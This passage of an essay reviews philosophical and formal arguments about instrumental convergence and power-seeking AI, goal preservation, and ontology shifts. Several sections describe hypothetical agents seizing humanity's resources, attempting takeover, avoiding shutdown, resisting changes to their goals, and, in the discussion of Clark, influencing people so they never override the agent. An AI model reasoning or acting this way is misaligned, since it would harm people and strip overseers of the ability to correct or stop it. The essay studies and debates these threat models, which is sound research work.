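An agent that cares about the human region will leave it untouched only if the region's state can matter to the agent at least as much as what the agent would gain by using the region. The proofs take a few lines, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who finds the informal argument obvious. The theorems are still useful because they show exactly what a critic has to deny.

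A toy world called the Bit Universe illustrates the trade-off. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn any 0 or 1, which yields one unit of energy but makes that bit permanently useless. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0.

Suppose an agent has a region of four bits and humans have another. The agent's region starts as 0000, and each 1 there is worth 1 to the agent. If it leaves the human region alone, it can get at most 2, by burning two of its own bits and using the energy to flip the other two. If it burns the four human bits instead, it can flip all four of its own and get 4, so an agent indifferent to the human region burns it.

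Now suppose the human region starts as 1111 and the agent values each 1 there at *w*. Leaving the region alone yields 2 + 4*w* and burning it yields 4, so the agent spares it only if *w* exceeds 0.5. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold, since *u* is 2, U(*b*) is 4 and Δu_h is 4*w*. An agent that values the human 1s 40% as much as its own burns all four, and one that values them 60% as much burns none.

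The threshold is 0.5 because the agent must use up two human bits to gain each additional 1 in its own region. One supplies energy that the agent would otherwise have gotten by burning a bit of its own, and the other supplies the energy to flip the bit it saved. If better technology let the agent get more energy from each human bit, it would have to care more about people before it spared them.

An agent can also care about the people's region without wanting what they want. Suppose people need the pattern 1010, and the agent values a 1 in their region exactly as much as a 1 in its own. Leaving them alone would give it a total of 4, but it can get 5 by burning three of the six 0s in the two regions and flipping the other three. Both 0s in the people's pattern disappear. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that if an agent values 1s in a region at all, it leaves at most one 0 there.

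One reply, which they attribute to the physicist Frank Tipler, is that the universe contains so many resources that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They answer that even with plenty elsewhere, an agent would have reason to strip the Earth too, unless doing so would use up more than the agent could get from it. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds on average about 100 million joules in living matter.

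The Bit Universe shows why abundance might not help. If the agent gets another region of 0000, where each 1 is again worth 1, it can reach a total of 4 without touching an all-1s human region that it doesn't care about. But it can reach 6 by burning that region, so it gains as much from burning it as before, because the new region brings more bits to flip as well as more fuel. Abundance would protect people if the agent ran out of uses for energy, which an agent with a maximizing goal may never do.

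Another reply is that trade and cooperation are also useful for many different goals, so intelligent agents will tend to behave ethically. In the model, an agent that is indifferent to people trades with them only while trade brings it more than force would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this incentive to trade is reasonable protection against a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole, but not against one that is much more powerful.

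The model has several limitations. It can cover regions that contain people or other agents only by assuming that the agent can predict the results of its actions there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the model can't predict when a real agent with limited computing power would start to behave this way. Theorems 2 and 3 show only that the agent takes something from the human region, which could be just the sunlight on an empty stretch of desert. The near-total destruction comes from the Bit Universe example, where everything is fuel and the agent can't use anything without ruining it.

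In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that these theorems are really about how an agent weighs one value against another. This fairly describes Theorem 3. Whether the agent takes the resources depends on how much it cares about people, which the theorem does not specify. But an agent that wants only paperclips has no other value to weigh against them.

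### If nobody knows the goal

The examples so far start from a known goal. The claim that most goals lead to acquiring resources is harder to show, because it requires some way of counting goals or assigning probabilities to them.

Gallow tests the claim by imagining a superintelligent agent whose desires are chosen at random. Each complete way the world might go gets a score for how well it satisfies the agent. He assumes that every world has the same expected score, that a score is as likely to be any given amount above that value as the same amount below it, and that one world's score gives no information about another's. The agent maximizes expected utility.

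Under these assumptions, an agent making a one-off decision is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. Gallow finds that when there are more options or later choices, random desires do favour some acts, though not the ones people usually worry about.

One bias is towards acts with more predictable outcomes. An act's expected utility is an average of the scores of its possible outcomes, and averages tend to be less extreme than single scores. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an act with only one possible outcome has standard deviation σ, while the expected utility of an act with four equally likely outcomes has standard deviation σ/2. The more predictable act is therefore more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the agent has three acts to choose from, and the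 probabilities that it chooses each are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

The agent is also biased towards acts that give it more choices later. Suppose it can take the one prize on offer today and end the game, or wait and choose from four prizes tomorrow. If the scores of all five prizes come from the same distribution, today's prize has a one-in-five chance of being the best, so the agent waits with probability 80%.

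The agent also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can either keep its present desires and choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new ones that will make it choose *a*. It may care about the change itself, so it has three outcomes to compare: keeping its desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. Changing is best only if the last outcome scores highest, which happens a third of the time if the three scores come from the same distribution.

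Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, developing technology, becoming more intelligent or surviving. Becoming more intelligent may even leave more to chance, since the agent can't foresee what its improved self will choose. A bias towards having more choices can also lead an agent to risk its survival. If a "safe" option ends the game, while surviving a round of Russian roulette leads to further decisions, an agent with random desires can favour Russian roulette.

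He also stresses that a bias doesn't necessarily make any particular act likely. Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either. He concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but doesn't make catastrophe the default outcome.

Gallow had earlier posted a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, for comment, and one reader objected that the fifty-fifty result compares whole plans when what matters is the first step. Suppose an agent has ten plans, nine of which begin with building better tools. Even if each plan is equally likely to be the best, there is a 90% chance that the best one begins with building tools. In an earlier reply to the same reader, Gallow had accepted that having more such plans favours the early step, but noted that those plans may also leave more to chance. He said he didn't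 know which effect would be larger in the reader's more complicated example.

The assumption that scores are independent is also very strong. Under it, an agent's favourite world could contain a million paperclips, while an otherwise identical world with one more could be among its least favourite. Several readers objected that an agent should usually value similar worlds similarly.

The storage limit strengthens this objection. If a goal's scores for different worlds are unrelated, the goal usually has no pattern, and no physical agent could store it. The goals that an agent can hold need some pattern, such as "more paperclips are better", and many such patterns make resources useful. This doesn't show that most of them do, since "deliver the milk" and "stay switched off" are short goals too. But the storage limit excludes almost all of the goals that Gallow's result covers, so we can infer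 little from it about the goals that remain.

Gallow chose what seemed to him the most natural way to represent ignorance about an agent's desires. He asked anyone who rejected it to propose a better one, which is still a good challenge. Another reader suggested that the only non-arbitrary choice is the distribution of goals that real training methods produce, and doubted that this distribution would be as harmful as the usual arguments assume.

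### When power can predict what an agent will do

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, is somewhat more favourable to convergence and assumes less about how goals arise. Tarsney considers expected-utility maximizers with random scores for a finite set of final outcomes. The distribution of scores must treat all outcomes alike, give every region of possible scores some chance, and make it almost certain that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. The scores don't have to be independent.

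He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. A means is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose an option that offers more of it as one that offers less, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the option that offers more, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses that option with probability 1. Each definition must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions.

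Tarsney defines power as the ability to influence the probabilities of different outcomes. In each situation, an agent's choices can bring about a set of "lotteries", each of which assigns probabilities to outcomes. The table shows his four ways of comparing two situations, A and B.

| A gives more power than B if | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | It is more likely to choose A |
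| A offers every lottery that B offers, and lets the agent shift each of them slightly in any direction | It almost certainly chooses A |
| A offers every lottery that B offers and others too, after some relabelling of the outcomes | It is at least as likely to choose A |
| After some relabelling, A also lets the agent shift each of B's lotteries slightly in any direction | It is more likely to choose A |

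Relabelling lets Tarsney compare situations that lead to different outcomes. For example, a choice of three cakes can count as more power than a choice of two pies, even though the menus have no items in common.

These results give some support to the familiar claim that agents with different goals tend to seek the same things, such as survival and resources. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, which would give it roughly the same lottery over outcomes as being destroyed, so survival only adds to its options. Money, energy and computing power come close to improving an agent's prospects whatever its goals, though Tarsney says this requires considerable idealisation.

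Gallow warned that some definitions make it trivial that power is worth having. If power has no downsides by definition, then it is worth having, but so are birthday candles with no downsides. Tarsney accepts that his results are elementary, but points out that they also apply when pursuing power has downsides. If a situation improves an agent's prospects in every respect, the agent will accept some small risk of a worse outcome to reach it. He admits that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, so his first two definitions can rarely rank an agent's options. The two that allow relabelling cover more cases, but still leave many pairs of situations unranked.

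He also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what random agents will prefer. His proof uses a choice between two options. With four possible outcomes, for example, option A lets the agent eliminate one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

Suppose an agent is easy to please and gives three outcomes a score of 1 and the fourth a score of 0. It prefers option A, which lets it eliminate the bad outcome and be certain of a 1, while option B gives an expected score of at most 5/6. An agent that is hard to please and gives only one outcome a score of 1 prefers option B, because B offers a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. We can't say which option offers more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, without knowing which kind of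 agent is more common.

The difficulty mostly disappears when an agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An expected-utility maximizer can do no better than this, even if it doesn't value power for its own sake, because it could then choose its favourite outcome. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. So convergence predicts more about an agent that has a good chance of taking control of everything than about one in a world full of rivals, where seeking power is risky and may rule out other things it wants, such as a quiet life.

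How much risk an agent will take depends on what it expects to get otherwise. Suppose success gives it utility 1 and failure gives it 0. An agent that already expects 0.99 will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 99%. But if an agent's utility is proportional to the number of paperclips, and cooperating with people would yield a millionth of what it could make by controlling everything, a chance of success slightly better than one in a million would be enough. A maximizing goal makes the most difference here, because an outcome that satisfies other agents can be worth almost nothing to a maximizer compared with what it could get by taking over.

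The argument has a gap even for agents that could gain near-absolute power, because one agent's gain in power need not leave others with less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer, as it would if an agent wanted to build factories where people wanted to live.

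### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the standard argument combines three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger one is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power. The strongest, which the argument for catastrophe requires, is that they are likely to pursue so much power that succeeding would permanently disempower humanity.

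Thorstad illustrates the gaps with money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Most people want some money and hope to be paid for their work, but few would seriously harm others to get more, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world.

He finds the same gaps in the best-known formal argument, a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* models an agent that moves between states and collects rewards that depend on which state it is in. It shows that, in a precise sense, most ways of assigning the rewards favour moves that keep more options open. An agent that is switched off can usually never leave that state, so most assignments favour avoiding it.

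A simplified version shows how the counting works. Suppose an agent can end up switched off, on in room A, or on in room B. If it values these results at 3, 2 and 1 respectively, it does best by being switched off. But there are six ways to assign the three values to the three results, and in four of them the agent does better by staying on.

Thorstad's main objection is that we can't predict what an actual agent will do from such a count, because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He imagines someone who could help an old woman across the street or rob her. Swapping the values of the two acts would turn a kind person into a robber, but that doesn't mean the person only narrowly avoided becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of bad rearrangements without making a bad character any more likely.

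The count also depends on how finely the modeller divides up the possibilities. Thorstad suggests replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the simplified example, if there were eight dream states alongside the two rooms, a dream state would have the highest value in 80% of assignments. If the counting argument worked, designers could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead treat all the dream states as much the same, counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

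Thorstad adds that avoiding shutdown is not the same as seizing control. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they give no extended argument for it. "Power" in their model means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent could seek it to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

These objections count against the claim that most agents will try to disempower humanity, but they give much less reason to think that a particular maximizing goal is safe. Someone who knows that an agent wants as many paperclips as possible doesn't need to count rearrangements of its values. Tarsney's problem with ranking options also disappears, because anyone who can predict the results can rank the options by expected paperclips. Such an agent would have no reason to go to Dreamland unless it expected more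 paperclips to exist as a result.

Thorstad's bank example works only for agents with several goals. His other values keep him from robbing the bank, but an agent with a single final goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, has no other values to stop it. It also doesn't need a separate reason to go from a moderate amount of power to a catastrophic amount, because its goal has no upper limit. It will keep seeking power as long as it expects more power to mean more paperclips.

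But even a single-minded maximizer has to weigh the downsides of acquiring resources. Gallow points out that something can be useful to have but not rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. He also rejects the reply that the downsides will be small for a superintelligence. A downside is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the downsides small assumes something about the agent's desires.

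We can estimate what an agent would lose by attacking people only if we know what it wants. A paperclip maximizer would lose paperclips. Its attack might fail and lead to its destruction, or might use up factories that trade would have kept running. This gives a weak agent, or one with strong rivals, a good reason to cooperate. But it protects people only while cooperation has the higher expected yield, and both risks would probably be smaller for a more capable agent.

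Having several goals doesn't guarantee safety either. In the Bit Universe, an agent that valued the human region's 1s at 0.4 still burned them all, and one that valued them at 1 still destroyed the pattern that people needed. Thorstad's scruples stop him from robbing banks because they are strong enough and concern the things that robbery would harm. An agent with a hundred goals, none of them about people, might have just as much reason to take people's resources as one that only wanted paperclips. Thorstad also doubts that developers would build agents with such badly mistaken values, partly because language models already understand morality quite well, but that concerns which goals are likely to arise.

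An agent with a strong concern for human welfare might still have one reason to disempower people. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that people's ability to override an agent lowers the expected success of almost any goal the agent regards as settled, because they might switch it off or change its goal before it succeeds. This argument doesn't depend on a distribution of goals, so it avoids Gallow's problem of how to draw goals at random. An agent that aimed to promote human welfare would have a reason not to destroy people, but it could still be rational for the agent to make sure they never used their power to override it, perhaps by influencing the few who held that power.

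Clark makes an exception for agents that think an override might correct their mistakes, since they have a reason to keep it available. He also concedes that his argument shows only the direction of the incentive, not its size. An agent might still leave people in control if taking control would set back its goals more than the risk of being overridden.

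## Does a maximizing goal survive when the agent's concepts change?

If an agent wants as many paperclips as possible, we can predict much of what it will do, provided it keeps wanting them. It might stop either because it learns something that leaves its concept of a paperclip without a clear meaning, or because it decides to want something else.

### How a goal loses its meaning

Suppose an agent's world model describes each possible future as a list of objects, such as 40 factories, 9 million paperclips and a lake. Its utility function finds "paperclips" on the list and returns the number beside it. When the agent learns an ordinary fact, such as the existence of another factory, the list changes but the function still works. Then the agent finds a model that predicts its observations better, in which a future is a pattern of values in quantum fields rather than a list of objects. The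 utility function gives these futures no score, because it has no rule for inputs of this kind.

An ontology shift is a change like this in the basic concepts of a world model. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature. It works out the temperature from the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, and the model may not include them. The agent can't plan how to achieve its goal until it has decided what the goal now means.

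A realistic agent probably wouldn't throw its old concepts away. According to *Ontology identification*, an article about this problem, it would use something like a map with several levels, thinking about wings when designing an aeroplane and atoms when doing chemistry. It could still count paperclips after learning about quantum fields. But the article warns that the problem could arise long before the agent learns any new physics, if it merely finds a more efficient way to represent the things it cares about.

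### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc's solution is to translate each state of the new model back into the old one and score it there. Let *U* be the utility function on the old states. Often no single old state matches a new state *s*, so his map φ gives a probability to each old state *o*, and the new score is a weighted average:

U_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) × *U*(*o*)

The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc compares states only by how they behave, not by their names. He adds a second map, from the old model to the new one, and looks for a pair of maps that lets each model simulate the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts an action's effect there, and translates the prediction back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar observations. A program starts with random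 maps and adjusts them to reduce the total mismatch.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map from ten runs, with the probabilities rounded.

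| New square | Matching old square | Score if only the right end counts | Score if further right is always better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The third column shows de Blanc's own example, in which the agent still heads for the right end. The last column applies his map to a maximizing goal under which the four old squares scored 0, 1, 2 and 3.

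De Blanc offers the method as a first attempt. It is ad hoc, covers only models with a finite number of states, and takes too much computing for large ones. His program also got stuck on several different maps before it found this one, so an agent that used it might end up with a worse translation.

### The diamond maximizer

More computing power wouldn't solve the problem by itself. *Diamond maximizer* poses the problem of writing a program that would create as much diamond as possible if run on an impossibly large computer. The goal is deliberately simple. The agent's utility is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, which is how the problem defines diamond. The program still has to find diamonds in its own world model, even though nobody has to explain human values to it.

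AIXI can't pursue a goal about carbon atoms, even with infinite computing power, because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict what it will sense. One of them might contain a perfect simulation of every atom on Earth, but there is no general rule for finding the carbon in an arbitrary program.

*Ontology identification* therefore describes a more restricted hypothetical agent, AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all simulated universes of classical atoms. Every simulation labels carbon atoms with the number 6, so the utility function can count the 6s attached to exactly four other 6s. This works until AIXI-atomic sees the results of quantum experiments. It can't conclude that the classical picture is wrong, because it has no other kind of hypothesis. The simplest explanation left is that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its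 camera. AIXI-atomic then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer, and nobody can predict what actions it would take.

A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and keep making diamonds. The article calls this "utility rebinding" and reports no known formula for it. Rebinding can also force the agent to settle questions that the old goal left open. Carbon-14 behaves chemically like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and a designer who had never heard of neutrons could not have said whether it counts as carbon. Similarly, if what we value in persons turns out to depend on several mental abilities, we have to decide how much to care about a creature, such as a chimpanzee, that has only some of them.

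### Does every translation distort the goal?

These difficulties suggest an argument against strong orthogonality. More intelligent agents tend to develop more accurate models, and a utility function is easiest to state in terms of a particular model. An agent's intelligence therefore affects which goals come naturally to it.

An old goal could survive unchanged if each new model only added detail to the last, as a street plan adds detail to a map of the motorways. Physics hasn't developed that way. Relativity has no place for Newton's absolute time, so matching the two theories requires distorting one of them. An agent could look for the translation between models that distorts least, as de Blanc's does, but there are many ways to measure distortion, and choosing between them seems more a matter of preference than of correct reasoning.

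On this view, a goal looks natural only within a certain range of intelligence. An insect can't want paperclips because it has no concept of them. A mind far beyond ours might find "paperclip" as arbitrary a category as we would find "objects last touched on a Tuesday".

This counts against strong orthogonality as an exact claim. If an agent's best model contains no ready-made concept of a paperclip, specifying the goal takes more than a 50-bit pointer, but not necessarily much more. A page of text describing paperclips takes about 16,000 bits, one sixty-millionth of the storage in Carlsmith's trillion-parameter example. An agent that has to deal with people will probably need the concept anyway, to predict what they do in offices. The point about choosing between translations is harder to answer. We may be unable to predict which version of a goal an agent ends up with, but this doesn't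 show that the agent will end up without one.

Some concepts may translate without any arbitrary choice. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different concepts. They ask when the first agent can be sure that the second agent's concepts, whatever they are, determine its own.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. An agent can learn the temperature from either of two well-separated chunks of the gas, and once it knows the temperature, examining one chunk gives it no further information about the other. So any concept that explains everything the chunks have in common must include the temperature in some form. They prove that a concept is certain to carry over if it can be learned from either part alone and explains everything the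 parts have in common. Without further assumptions, no other concept has that guarantee. The guarantee is weaker when a concept meets these conditions only approximately.

The proof assumes that the two models agree about the parts of the world in question. Ontology shifts often happen because the old model made a wrong prediction, but the old and new models can still agree about ordinary gases and office supplies. The design of a batch of paperclips plausibly has both properties. Any one clip reveals the design, and once the design is known, the scratches on one clip don't help predict the scratches on another. A paperclip maximizer could probably keep that concept after adopting a new physics, though it would still need a rule for borderline objects.

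### Goals that need little translation

Goals about the agent's own input survive most easily. De Blanc points out that the possible sequences of sensations stay the same when the agent's model of the world changes, so an agent that maximizes a reward signal can keep its goal whatever it learns about physics. But De Blanc leaves open what should happen when an agent replaces its sensors, and a machine that redesigned its own hardware would have to decide which of the new signals was its reward.

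Other maximizing goals also depend very little on physics. The decimals of pi are defined mathematically, and only the idea that a machine has calculated one needs a physical definition. An agent that wants copies of a particular bit string can recognise them in silicon, DNA or a medium nobody has discovered yet.

The concept of energy is less stable than Tegmark's exemption for physical quantities suggests. Before Einstein, nobody counted mass as a form of energy, so a nineteenth-century energy maximizer would later have had to decide whether a rock's mass counted. If it decided to count mass, it would have had a reason to acquire the rock.

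So the caveat about concepts doesn't exclude every dangerous goal. It could still matter for an agent that starts with a vaguer one.

### A distorted goal can still be a maximizing goal

In the corridor, the translated scores for the maximizing goal are 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. Because the steps are uneven, the agent prefers a coin toss between squares 3 and 5, worth 2.25 on average, to a guaranteed square 4, worth 2. With even steps it would have been indifferent. But the agent still prefers every square to the one on its left.

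Something similar could happen with paperclips. Suppose the old concept didn't specify how small a paperclip can be. If only one-gram clips count, the agent can make 1,000 of them from a kilogram of steel. If a clip-shaped cluster of a million iron atoms counts, it can make about ten billion billion. The agent would fill the world with very different things depending on how it translated the old concept, but it would want the steel either way.

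De Blanc's method could put a ceiling on a maximizing goal. Each translated score is an average of old scores, so it can't exceed the best score in the old model. If the best state in the old model was a warehouse of 1,000 paperclips, a trillion paperclips can't score more than 1,000 after translation, and at some point further paperclips add nothing. The agent would then resemble Bostrom's maker of exactly 32 paperclips, which could still want more resources. But the ceiling comes from matching whole states, and an agent that translated the concept of a paperclip and then counted paperclips would have no ceiling.

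### Would the agent translate carefully?

An agent seems to have a strong reason to translate its goal correctly, because a careless translation would lead it to make things that its present goal doesn't value.

The agent can't use its present goal to judge the candidate translations directly. Suppose the diamond maximizer is wondering whether diamonds made of carbon-14 count. To find out which answer leads to more diamond, it would already need to know whether they do. It can reject a translation under which none of the diamonds it has already made were real. But if several translations agree about every familiar case, its old goal gives it no way to choose between them.

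The agent can still hedge by making diamonds out of carbon-12, which count under either definition. Unless rivals forced it to decide quickly, it could also postpone the decision and think for longer, while collecting matter and energy that would be useful whatever "diamond" turns out to mean. Confusion about its goal would then give it an extra reason to acquire resources.

An agent could also ask its programmers how to translate its goal, as *Ontology identification* suggests. An agent that reliably did so would be much safer, because people would have a say in what its goal became. But its concept of a programmer might need translating too. In the article's example, the agent remembers that programmers are made of carbon atoms but can find only quantum fields.

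### When nothing is left to maximize

Some goals might not survive translation into new concepts. *Which values are stable under ontology* suggests that many human values will fit badly into more sophisticated models, because those values grew out of rough rules of thumb. For example, someone may think it important never to bet, and then realise that every decision under uncertainty is a kind of bet. Since they can't avoid betting, the value no longer tells them what to do.

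In the discussion that followed, one reader answered that when people learned they are collections of atoms, they redefined what they valued and went on valuing one another. Another described a robot that cares only about pleasure and has nothing to redefine when it learns that no being in its universe can have experiences.

So a maximizing goal can become empty because its concept covers everything or because it covers nothing. Neither seems likely for paperclips. A box of paperclips looks and behaves differently from an empty box, and any good replacement for the agent's model has to predict that difference. A goal of saving souls is more likely to become empty, because a model can drop souls without its predictions getting worse. But a method like de Blanc's, which looks for whatever plays the same role in the new model, might still give Tegmark's heaven-seeking AI something to maximize.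 If going to church saved souls in the old model, the closest match in the new one might be church attendance.

*The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) makes the stronger claim that minds whose utility functions don't map coherently onto the physics of our universe won't process information in any meaningful way. That seems too strong, at least for agents that are never completely certain of their physics.

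Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, raised the case of an agent that maximizes phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought escaped from burning things. He asked why a paperclip maximizer would be possible if a phlogiston maximizer is not. Yudkowsky replied that he would give the same answer for both, and pointed to the argument about AIXI-atomic.

Suppose the phlogiston maximizer now thinks there is one chance in a million that phlogiston exists. Plan A would produce 1,000 units if it does, and plan B would produce 10. The expected amounts are 0.001 and 0.00001 units, so the agent chooses plan A, as it would have when it was sure, because dividing every score by a million doesn't change their order. The agent will therefore behave as if phlogiston were real, and it could use up many laboratories searching for it.

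If the agent is certain that phlogiston doesn't exist, the goal of maximizing it has no influence on what the agent does, as with the apples whose number had to be both even and odd. Whether the agent is then harmless depends on what else it wants. For example, an agent that cared a great deal about phlogiston and very slightly about gold would now maximize gold.

An agent could also do its damage before its concepts change. An AI that has learned modern physics knows that paperclips are made of quantum fields, so the discovery that misleads AIXI-atomic would not surprise it. *Ontology identification* rightly notes that physicists have held their current view for less than a century and may still replace it. But people already make paperclips without a final theory of physics, and an agent could make enough of them to be dangerous without one.

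### Choosing a different goal

The agent might also change its goal on purpose. Yudkowsky's main argument that it wouldn't is about Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to commit murder. If Gandhi were offered a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he opposes murder now and expects that taking the pill would lead to murders. Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximizer likewise won't rewrite itself to promote the welfare of sapient life, since its future self would then make fewer paperclips.

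*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) considers a paperclip maximizer that has begun to wonder whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. The agent has reason to ask only which goal would lead to more paperclips, and the answer will nearly always be its current one.

Bostrom calls an agent's preservation of its final goals "goal-content integrity" and thinks it is in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself or move to another machine may not care what happens to any particular copy, as long as something continues to pursue its goal. The argument covers only final goals. An intelligent agent will change its instrumental goals all the time as it learns which methods work.

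Bostrom lists several exceptions besides saving the storage that a complicated goal needs, including social signalling. An agent may miss out on good deals if others can inspect its goals and see that it would break its promises. It could then gain by making promise-keeping a final goal and letting them check. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the same example.

Other agents may also care what the agent's goals are. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* describes a case in which a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip maximizer, reads its source code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If refusing would end paperclip production and obeying would leave even one factory running, the maximizer should obey, because that would yield more paperclips.

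Finally, an agent might have goals about its own goals. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to be motivated by compassion. People do something like this when they decide to have a child, expecting to love the child for its own sake although they may not like children now.

The first two exceptions could make an agent safer, but only if someone can bargain with it or threaten it, and a singleton has nobody it needs to impress or obey. The third applies only to an agent that already has a goal about goals, which excludes an agent whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

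The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject the basic argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They hold that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. An agent is irrational in this sense if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has. An agent that abandons a goal doesn't fail in this way, because it no longer has the goal.

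In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic illustrated the dispute with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest after the first unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She doesn't press it, so she paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall. On the paper's view, she is never irrational. The critic replied that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue then and keeping the goal is necessary to get it painted.

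Whether the goal survives depends largely on how the agent judges the future. Suppose it can either keep its goal and make 100 paperclips, or switch to valuing pebbles, of which a million already exist.

| How the agent scores the future | Keep the goal | Switch to pebbles |
|---|---|---|
| By its present goal | 100 | 0 |
| By whatever goal it will have then | 100 | 1,000,000 |

An agent of the first kind guards its goal, but another participant in the discussion pointed out that one of the second kind would be eager to swap its goal for an easier one. Southan replied that the argument assumes neither kind, and that he and his co-authors don't predict that AIs will change their goals. They claim only that an agent that did so would not be making a mistake about means. He also found it plausible that AIs might have preferences of the first kind for other reasons.

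An agent with a maximizing goal, in the sense used here, belongs in the first row. It ranks whole outcomes by how many paperclips they contain, and a future in which it has lost interest in paperclips contains fewer of them. The critic seems right about such an agent. The paper's point still matters for agents that have goals in a looser sense, because we can't assume they would defend those goals.

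### What research on self-modifying agents has shown

An agent may want to keep its goal but be unable to. If it rewrites its own code, it needs some assurance that the new version will pursue the same goal. Researchers call a design "tiling" if it can approve successors that share its goal and can approve further successors in the same way, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. This is hard to achieve because a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. An agent that trusts only what it can prove therefore has difficulty approving a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

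Yudkowsky cites slow tiling designs for self-modifying agents that get around such problems. In his exchange with Geraschenko, he wrote that they "seem to directly show stability of arbitrary goals". This is good evidence that idealised agents of this kind need not give up a goal like making paperclips once they can examine themselves. Practical machines might still be able to keep only some goals stable, as Christiano has suggested.

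The designs don't solve the problem of translation either. *Diamond maximizer* treats staying stable under self-modification and finding diamonds in an unfamiliar physics as separate problems, and the second remains even for an agent that can't modify itself. An agent could pass an exact copy of its utility function to every successor, and a successor might still have to work out what counts as carbon after the next discovery in physics.

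## Does competition remove narrow goals, and what would replace them?

Gandhi's pill and the tiling designs are about an agent deciding whether to keep its own goal. But an agent with rivals can preserve its goal perfectly and still end up with almost nothing, if keeping the goal makes it grow more slowly than they do.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, posted in April 2026 by a writer using the name lumpenspace, argues that when agents compete and improve themselves in a complicated world, those that directly value intelligence, open options and a better understanding of the world have the advantage. This is its main reason for not expecting paperclip maximizers to inherit the future.

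### What a narrow goal costs

According to the post, any ambitious agent has to learn enough science and strategy to beat everyone else, and then defend its share of the future. A highly capable paperclip maximizer must also keep its concept of a paperclip clear through repeated ontology shifts, go on wanting paperclips after learning that the desire was an accident of training, and refuse changes that would make its motives better suited to competition. An agent that simply wants more intelligence or more options supposedly avoids most of this extra work.

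The post also argues from evolution. Intelligence helps an animal in nearly every niche, unlike a claw, which helps in only one. An agent that covers planets with identical objects has stopped improving, so better agents will overrun it. The post claims that human goals show where this leads, since an urge to explore the next valley grew into mapping the cosmic microwave background, and a desire for status somehow led to category theory and rockets.

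These examples show that goals can broaden as minds improve, but not that they converge on intelligence. People also invented birth control and Las Vegas, as the post acknowledges. Selection still favours people who want many children, but it works over generations, and people with many other aims have transformed the planet in a few centuries.

### Land's position

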